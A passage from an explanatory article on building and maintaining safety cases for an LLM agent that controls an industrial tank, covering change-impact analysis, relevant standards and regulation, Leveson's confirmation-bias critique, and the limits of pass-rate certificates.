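|---|---|
| New model version | Conduct under faults and under attack |
| New instructions or prompt | Conduct under faults and under attack |
| New tool | The gate, because the tool may offer another route to the PLC; conduct under faults and under attack |
| New document source | Conduct under attack, and under faults if the documents affect the agent's decisions |
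| Wider setpoint limits | The gate, the simulation, and conduct under faults and under attack |
| Larger inlet valve | The protective system, the simulation, and conduct under faults and under attack |
| Newly published method of attack | Conduct under attack |

Changing the agent's model doesn't affect how fast the shut-off valve closes, so the claim about the protective system remains valid. A safety case that relies mainly on independent protection therefore takes less work to maintain as well as to build. If the case relied entirely on the agent's behavior, each new model would require reassessing almost all of it.

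Someone has to trace these effects through the argument. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid observe that many safety engineers struggle with this because they lack a systematic method, and propose a process based on the goal structure. An engineer starts at the changed item, such as the model version in the context, and follows the arrows to every claim that depends on it. This works only if the safety case already records the model version.

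Hawkins suggests restricting or even halting operations during the review. The tank's agent could be limited to giving advice until it has passed the fault tests again and withstood new attacks. The owner also needs protection against unannounced changes. A contract can require the supplier to keep a fixed model version available, and running a small set of standard scenarios every night may reveal changes in the agent's answers.

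### Standards and official guidance

Owners will find only partial standards to follow. In joint guidance, CISA and other national agencies warn that current international AI standards are mostly designed for ordinary IT systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants.

Under IEC 61511, which covers plant safety systems, plant operators must analyse their hazards, decide how much risk each safety function has to remove, and keep the safety system sufficiently separate from the ordinary controls. They must also assess security risks, test the safety system throughout its life and control modifications to it. The standard has no rules specific to LLMs, but this matters little as long as the agent stays outside the safety system.

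ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) connects AI to functional safety. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The tank agent with its separate level switch is an example of the second case. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods and risk factors but doesn't set requirements.

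A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set these requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because existing functional safety standards don't fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. According to DIN, the German standards body, the requirements in Part 1 are intended for use alongside those standards. The series will also consider how security threats can affect safety. Part 3, which contains examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

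The University of York has published two methods for building the safety argument. AMLAS (2021) covers a machine-learning component's safety requirements, training data, learning process, verification and deployment. A plant owner who rents an LLM usually can't supply evidence about its training data or learning process, so that part of the argument would stay undeveloped. SACE (2022) covers the whole autonomous system, including its operating context, hazardous scenarios, and behaviour when it leaves that context. It suits the tank agent better because the owner can define all of these.

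CISA recommends testing the AI in simple simulations first, then in more realistic ones, including hardware-in-the-loop, and moving it into production for further tests only after sufficient testing in simulation. It adds that virtual controllers can speed up the work when physical effects don't need modelling.

Under the same guidance, owners should update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the failure states the AI introduces and the steps for bypassing or replacing it. They should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. The tank's safety case allows only one trip in ten years, so one threshold could be a second trip within a year.

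The European Union's AI Act will set legal requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. An agent that adjusts setpoints isn't necessarily a safety component, so the owner has to establish whether the requirements apply.

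### Confirmation bias and paper safety

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, is the best-known critic of safety cases. Leveson examined them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and later summarised the main objection, confirmation bias, in a message to a mailing list for safety engineers (Leveson, 2014). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is and overlook the rest, and so do reviewers.

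The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers, and that a careful one would have prevented the loss. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. An owner whose agent has run a tank for six months without a trip will be tempted to make the same assumption.

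A safety case can also leave out a hazard that later causes an accident. SHP, a British safety magazine, reported from a 2012 conference that nobody at Buncefield had completed a quantitative risk assessment for an overflow, because the site's official safety report didn't require one.

Leveson prefers prescriptive regulation, which tells companies exactly what to do, and argues that a required process isn't subject to confirmation bias because nobody chooses which information to give the regulator. Civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, works this way. Safety cases also need many expert reviewers. In 2014, by Leveson's figures, Norway had about 100 specialists overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

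Tracy White, another participant in the discussion, replied that a company can carry out every prescribed step without explaining why those steps are sufficient for its particular project. This point is strong for new systems such as LLM agents that command industrial equipment, because Leveson's preferred rules rest on historical precedent and these agents have almost none. Leveson also wrote that some US companies promoted safety cases to escape strict procedures. The 2011 paper made a similar suggestion, and Wilkinson replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that complying with safety case rules was neither cheap nor easy.

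Supporters of safety cases accept part of the criticism. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. To reduce this risk, Hawkins's later paper proposes that after each step of the argument, the people writing a safety case must look for significant reasons why it could be wrong, then record and answer them before continuing. People who did not work on the case then review it.

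Hawkins demonstrates the method on an insulin pump. The initial hazards are low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The search for challenges adds a fourth, allergic reaction, because experience with earlier pumps shows that patients can react to the materials. In the same way, someone who had considered only overflow might discover that the tank agent can run the tank's pump dry.

How well this works in practice is uncertain. The pump is a simplified illustration, and Hawkins leaves validation on more complex systems to future work. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Authors who must challenge their own argument may also record only the challenges they can answer.

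Simulation lets testers remove much of the freedom to choose evidence, because they can fix the scenarios, the number of runs and the scoring rule before the first run, as a prescriptive regulator would. The safety case should then account for every run in the evaluator's log and explain why the testers discarded any of them. The red team can report directly to the independent reviewers, so that the people who want the project to go ahead can't leave out an attack that worked.

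### A single pass mark or certificate

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate, which would give a simpler answer, for agents in fields such as banking and healthcare. An agent that passes at least 95 percent of its test scenarios gets approval, one that passes between 80 and 95 percent needs a person's approval, and one that passes less than 80 percent may not go into service.

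This rule is easy to understand and software can enforce it, but it gives every scenario the same weight. If the tank agent passes 380 of 400 scenarios, it reaches the 95 percent mark, even if its 20 failures include every scenario in which the level sensor reads low. In a safety case, the claim about faults would not hold until the owner had dealt with those 20 failures.

The value of a pass rate also depends on how well the scenarios expose faults. Tuan and Sanyal introduced 25 faults into agents to see whether automatically generated tests would find them. Tests from their own method, which generates scenarios from a formal description of an industry's rules, detected 40 percent of the faults, so an agent could contain most of the faults and still pass every test. Three simpler methods detected between 48 and 57 percent, although with so few faults these differences may be due to chance.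 The scenarios from their method covered 48 percent of the legal requirements on a separate checklist, while the proposed certificate requires at least 95 percent coverage.

Turning a safety case into a single number wouldn't solve the problem. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence a whole argument deserves, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* finds little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. A single figure for the tank would also combine the strong evidence about the shut-off valve with the weak evidence about attackers, so the owner couldn't see which needs more work.

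A safety case should become invalid when the agent changes, as the certificate does. A digital signature ties the certificate to particular versions of the agent's code, its model and the description of the industry's rules, and any change makes it invalid. A safety case can remain unrevised while somebody updates the agent. To catch this, the plant's software could compare the running agent with the versions listed in the case and restrict the agent to giving advice whenever they differ.
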